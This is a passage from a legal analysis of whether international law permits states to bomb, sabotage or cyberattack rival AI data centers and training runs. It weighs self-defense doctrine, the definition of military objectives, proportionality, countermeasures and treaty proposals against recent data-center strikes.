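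A state at peace with its target must satisfy both from the first strike, because hostilities between two states are enough to start an armed conflict. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the Gulf strikes, notes that Iran started such conflicts with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain simply by bombarding them.

### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states. The two main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A state acting in self-defense may use force only if milder measures would not work, and only as much as the danger requires.

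The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats to make attacks unnecessary. In 1996, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A warning to bomb a rival's cluster is therefore lawful only if the rival's training run would legally justify the bombing.

Read literally, Article 51 makes a state wait until an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, and they usually cite the Caroline affair of 1837. British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and burned the steamer Caroline, which was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

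Lawyers commonly call force preemptive if it responds to an imminent attack and preventive if it aims to stop a danger that may appear later, though usage varies. Preemptive force has considerable support, but most governments and scholars reject preventive force. In 2005 the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not let a state use force merely to protect what it sees as its security interests.

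Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but in these terms most MAIM attacks would be preventive. A half-trained model cannot be used to attack anyone. After the run, the owner would still have to turn the model into a weapon and decide to use it. A government that detects a 100-day run on day 30 also has up to 70 days to deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with Webster's test.

Some lawyers use a looser test, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but nonbinding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted a version of this test. It suits an attacker better, because a state may be unable to defend itself once its rival has superintelligence. But it still requires evidence that the rival has committed itself to an attack. Spies who follow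 a training run may learn when it will finish but not how the government plans to use the model.

### The Osirak precedent

Israel called its 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor self-defense. Its UN ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that the right of self-defense had broadened as weapons became more destructive. Supporters of MAIM make much the same argument about AI.

All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter. They told Israel not to repeat or threaten such attacks, said Iraq deserved redress, and affirmed every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. But they imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced only minor consequences for breaking the law.

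The precedent against attack applies most strongly to a declared data center that accepts inspections. Iraq's reactor was under international supervision, and the Security Council called Israel's raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. A state that had spent months demanding access to a suspected site before attacking it could argue that its case was different.

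A covert run has more in common with Syria's undeclared reactor at al-Kibar. The UN Security Council took no action after Israel bombed the reactor in 2007, and few governments objected. But Israel had not admitted the attack and Syria denied having a reactor, so other governments had little reason to take a legal position. Their silence is only weak evidence that they considered the raid lawful.

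After bombing Iran in June 2025, the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense of its ally Israel, which was already fighting Iran. A government that bombed a data center in peacetime could not cite an existing war.

### Whether a bid for superintelligence is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They maintain that, if so, sabotaging the project could be lawful self-defense.

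Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defense depends on an armed attack, so a state does not gain that right by calling something an act of war. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ said that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It also found that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model may be breaking a treaty, but it has not yet used force against anyone.

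Supporters of the claim can cite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, although the judges were considering which weapons a state might use in self-defense and did not say that fear for its survival gives a state the right to attack first. They could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake, which suggests that the law may allow more in such a case.

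The self-defense claim would be much stronger if a government had evidence that its rival was about to use AI against the government's nuclear forces, because the danger would then be an imminent attack and the data center might be part of it. The claim is weakest if the government fears that its rival will lose control of its AI, since Article 51 concerns attacks and this would be an accident, even if it were as deadly as a war.

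The law could change if attitudes shift as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but enough states would have to openly claim a right to stop such AI projects by force, and others would have to accept it. In 1981, the UN Security Council refused to accept a similar right to attack nuclear reactors.

### What makes a data center a military objective

In an armed conflict, a state may attack only military objectives, and all other objects are civilian. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

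Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, according to the *Ukraine Symposium* of the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, the American military academy. China is also a party, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. Customary law, which states create by following a practice they regard as legally required, uses the same definition and applies to all six countries. The protocol's rules apply only between its parties, so customary law would govern a war between the United States and China.

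According to Just Security, whether a data center makes an effective contribution depends on its current and intended future use. A site that processes military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI clearly does, while one that stores park rangers' personnel records does not. Authorities disagree about how close the link must be. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says the contribution need not be direct, but an International Law Association study group requires a close link to the fighting.

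The military advantage must be more than speculative, although it need not be immediate. Backup copies elsewhere reduce the advantage but do not remove it. The table applies both parts of the definition to three hypothetical sites during a war.

| Site | Effective contribution | Definite military advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Military training cluster | Yes, if the model is for intelligence, planning or weapons | Yes, if the attack would delay or prevent the model's use in the war |
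| Commercial cloud site | Only if armed forces use this site or almost certainly will | Yes, if the attack would hinder that military use |
| Covert run with no proven military use | Unproven | Unproven, even if the run breaks an agreement |

A military AI training cluster can stop being a lawful target when its run ends. According to Just Security, a data center that trained an already deployed model remains a lawful target only if the army is still using the site or plans to use it, perhaps to update the model. An attack after the run has finished may therefore be unlawful as well as useless.

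A covert run's secrecy and the owner's broken promise may show that the owner has something to hide, but they don't show that the model is meant for the armed forces. An attacker could argue that any government with a powerful model will eventually give it to its military. This may well be true, but Just Security would require near certainty about future use. A strike in peacetime is even harder to justify, because the data center cannot yet contribute to any fighting. If the attacker mainly fears that the rival will lose control of its AI, preventing that would be very valuable, but it wouldn't obviously count as a military advantage.

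### Doubtful evidence in the Gulf and Russia

The Amazon strikes show how hard it can be to prove what a data center is for. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Amazon sells cloud services to the American military, but Just Security says the contract is irrelevant. To be lawful targets, these particular buildings had to serve military operations, and no public evidence shows that they did.

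There is also some evidence against it. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises, unless an official permits otherwise. According to Just Security, any armed forces that used the Gulf sites more likely ran AI on them than stored data there, because a nearby data center responds faster. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) concludes that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

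Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting its enemies. But an attacker must establish a site's role before attacking it. On the prevailing view, it must treat a building as civilian if the building's status is in doubt. Some uncertainty is acceptable, and how much depends on what the attack would achieve, how likely it is to work, and how much civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. A government could not lawfully bomb a suspected data center to find out whether the covert run stopped.

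The Intercept (2026) cites law scholars who think military use can make the cloud a target. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, which would give them more protection than they have now. Under the existing definition of a military objective, even a civilian company's data center can become one if an army relies on it.

The Ukrainian data centers that Russia struck would meet the definition of a military objective if each one processed military intelligence, as Russia claims. Ukraine would need similar evidence about each Yandex site it struck. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both sides' justifications. Zelensky's statement that Ukraine responds "in kind" would not be enough to justify its strikes, because Protocol I forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal. The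 United States has not accepted that ban, so the difference between treaty and customary law could matter if China bombed an American data center and the United States wanted to bomb a Chinese one in return.

Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, a claim that others soon disputed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Even if it was true, interrupting propaganda is a doubtful military advantage, and so is making the public tired of the war. A comment about the 1999 Kosovo war suggested that bombing should have led Serbs to ask President Slobodan Milošević why they were fighting. The comment was criticized, and the Lieber Institute considers that criticism legally correct.

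### Companies that help pay for a war

The American definition of military action is broader than most. The Law of War Manual includes activities that sustain a war, so a state could attack an industry whose exports pay for the enemy's army. The usual example is the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War. Most other governments and many scholars think such revenue is too remote from the fighting to make an industry a lawful target.

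Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, raised this issue in the summer of 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) reports that drones hit more than 20 of the company's warehouses. By early August, the strikes had destroyed an estimated 17% to 22% of its storage capacity. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for making drones, and a Just Security article explains that this, if true, would make them lawful targets. But the evidence has to concern the individual warehouse, so it's not enough that the company pays taxes or that some of its other warehouses handle military goods.

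Under the broad American view, an AI company's commercial cloud site might qualify as a military objective if its income were important enough to the enemy's war effort. Under the narrower view, the attacker would need proof that the site itself had a military function. A military training cluster would qualify under either view. A covert run earns nothing while it remains secret, so the broad view would do little to justify attacking it.

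### Shared buildings and civilian harm

Armed forces often share commercial data centers with civilian customers. If part of a data center serves a military purpose, most lawyers consider the whole building a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* instead separately assesses the buildings and their support systems, the servers, and the data. It considers the buildings and cooling equipment unlikely to be military objectives by nature unless they are an integral part of military infrastructure.

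The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Just Security describes a disagreement over what to count in a shared building. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts damage to the civilian parts, but the United States and Israel do not if the attacker cannot hit the military part separately. If a military model used 100 racks of servers in a hall with 900 civilian ones, and the attacker could not hit those 100 separately, the ICRC would count the loss of the 900 against the attacker, while the United States would not.

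Both views count deaths and injuries that the attacker can foresee, including those that result from lost services. Trouble opening a banking app is normally an inconvenience, but losing important medical services may be more serious. After the Yandex strikes, the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reported that outages had affected glucose monitors as well as taxi apps and airport websites. Its data also suggest that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova depend on Yandex services. An attacker would struggle to predict such effects because cloud companies rarely publish what each building hosts.

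How soon the training could resume also affects proportionality. In the first section's example, a strike delays the run by 52 days if the project has to find slower replacements, but by only one day if it has an equally fast cluster ready. One day's delay would rarely justify serious civilian harm. An isolated military training cluster is the easiest of the three sites to attack without breaking this rule, because few civilians depend on it. At a commercial cloud site, the military share may be small and the civilian harm large. The law already forbids attacking a covert run with no proven military use, so the question of proportionality does not arise.

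Attackers must take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. They should use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if it could achieve the same military result with less damage, and they should hit only the military part of a site if they can. Protocol I requires a warning before attacks that may affect civilians, unless the circumstances do not permit one. An attacker would probably argue that a warning would give the project time to copy its checkpoint.

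The defender also has legal duties. Just Security recommends that armed forces use separate data centers, or at least keep their work away from medical and banking systems. South Korea keeps sensitive military documents in a dedicated center, so a North Korean attack in 2017 did not affect civilian services. The American military can use Amazon's self-contained modular data centers. A government that deliberately hid a military training run in a data center serving hospitals would probably breach those duties, but the attacker would still have to consider the patients.

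### When a cyber operation counts as force

The rules for cyberattacks are less settled. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical one. The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet qualified, because it broke centrifuges. Only some of them thought it was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to respond with force.

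By that reasoning, malicious software that ruined a cluster's chips would probably be a use of force, but software that spoiled the weights and left the chips intact might not be. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating an operation without physical damage as a use of force. Other governments could reasonably disagree, and a saboteur might see this uncertainty as an advantage.

During a war, the law of armed conflict bans attacks on civilian objects. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as an attack if it is likely to injure people or damage objects. Most of the manual's experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts. Some would also count a loss of function that engineers can fix by reinstalling software. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series*, on a conference about cyber conflict, describes this threshold as the field's most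 stubborn open question. A state that disabled a civilian cluster's software for a month could therefore have violated the ban under the broader view but not under the narrower one.

### Whether checkpoints are objects

States and experts also disagree about whether data is an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts said it was not, because the word ordinarily means something visible and tangible. Israel takes the same position. Critics reply that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that deleting a country's medical or tax records could hurt civilians far more than breaking one server. France holds that the rules protect civilian data as well as equipment.

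The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) says that Protocol I does little to settle whether data is an object, because it defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives. The question matters in Ukraine, where Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of wipers, which are programs that destroy data. More scholars have come to support treating data as an object since the Tallinn Manual.

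An attacker may want to destroy a training run's data, including its weights and checkpoints, more than the building. Suppose that during a war a cyber operation deletes every copy of a model but leaves the machines undamaged. Lawyers dispute whether data is an "object" under the law of war. If the model was for the armed forces, the deletion is lawful on either view, provided it does no excessive civilian harm. At a commercial cloud site, the dispute affects whether the loss of customers' files counts as civilian damage.

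Whether data legally counts as an object matters most when a covert run has no proven military use. If data is not an object, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect the model's weights. If it is, deleting them is unlawful even if the attacker damages nothing else. Either way, the staff are usually civilians.

Cyber operations can also spread beyond their intended target. Just before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia disrupted the satellite network of the American company Viasat. The attack caused extensive civilian damage, but Ukrainian officials quoted by the Lieber Institute said it had "no tactical impact" on their forces, which had prepared other means of communication. A well-prepared AI project would probably recover too, which makes heavy civilian damage harder to justify.

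### Countermeasures short of force

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is permissible as a response to another state's earlier breach. Under the conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must aim to make that state comply, must be proportionate, and must not involve force. Its effects should be reversible as far as possible, and it must stop once the other state complies.

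If two states had agreed not to train models above a certain size, a covert run above that size would be a breach, and the other state could respond with countermeasures. For instance, it could disrupt the project's network for ten days, which would stop the run but let it resume later from a checkpoint. Deleting every checkpoint would be harder to justify, because nobody could undo it if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. If there was no forbidden run, the responding state would itself have broken the law.

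Normally, the responding state must first demand that the other state comply, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. A developer that received such a notice could hide its checkpoints or disconnect its network. The International Law Commission allows urgent countermeasures without notice, and Britain has said that prior notice is not always necessary when a state responds to a covert cyber operation. A covert training run might justify similar secrecy, but no court has ruled on this.

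Without an agreement, training a model is generally lawful, so a rival state has no breach to respond to. The rival can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to sell chips. It could also plead necessity, a narrow excuse for breaking an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. This plea does not require the other state to have broken any law, so a rival that feared the other state would lose control of its AI might use it to defend a limited cyber operation. However, necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover bombing the data center.

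### Whether a treaty could authorize strikes

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would authorize members in advance to take "protective actions" against dangerous AI projects, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Such actions would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, and would have to be necessary and proportionate. The draft justifies them under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence would develop so quickly, and threaten so many people, that self-defense may have to start early.

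A state can consent to another state's use of force on its territory, possibly in a treaty. If a treaty member agreed in advance that inspectors' findings could lead to a strike on its own forbidden cluster, the other members would have a better legal case for attacking it. But lawyers disagree about whether such consent would still hold if the government withdrew it before the attack.

The 1960 Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee is a cautionary precedent for MIRI's draft. It gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to "take action" if someone overturned the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded Cyprus in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup. The treaty did not mention military force, and the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention. MIRI's draft is much clearer about force, but the UN Charter would still prevail if the two conflicted.

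The draft treaty would also allow action against countries that never joined, much as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. Those countries have not consented to being attacked, and a treaty cannot take away a nonmember's rights under the UN Charter. Members would have to show that they had a real right of self-defense, and writing Article 51 into the treaty would not create one. Widespread support for the treaty might slowly change what governments consider an imminent threat, but a nuclear-armed nonmember would probably keep objecting.

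Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions against anyone it decides is threatening international peace, and can authorize force if milder measures would be inadequate. It does not need to wait for an imminent attack, so it could treat a covert training run as such a threat. A resolution would need votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members. But the United States and China, the countries most able to train a frontier model, both have a veto, as do Russia, Britain and France.

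Even without a veto, the Security Council might act too slowly. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council took 119 days to authorize force, longer than a 100-day training run. It could save time by adopting a standing resolution that let inspectors' findings trigger an agreed response. The permanent members might accept such a rule for other countries but would be unlikely to accept it for themselves.

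Even with the Council's permission, the attackers would have to obey the law of armed conflict. If the forbidden model had no military use, the data center might remain a civilian object, which they could not lawfully target even though the Council had authorized force. The Council could try to solve this by ordering the owner to shut the site down or surrender the chips, and by authorizing troops to enforce the order. The troops would have to reach the cluster before the run finished.
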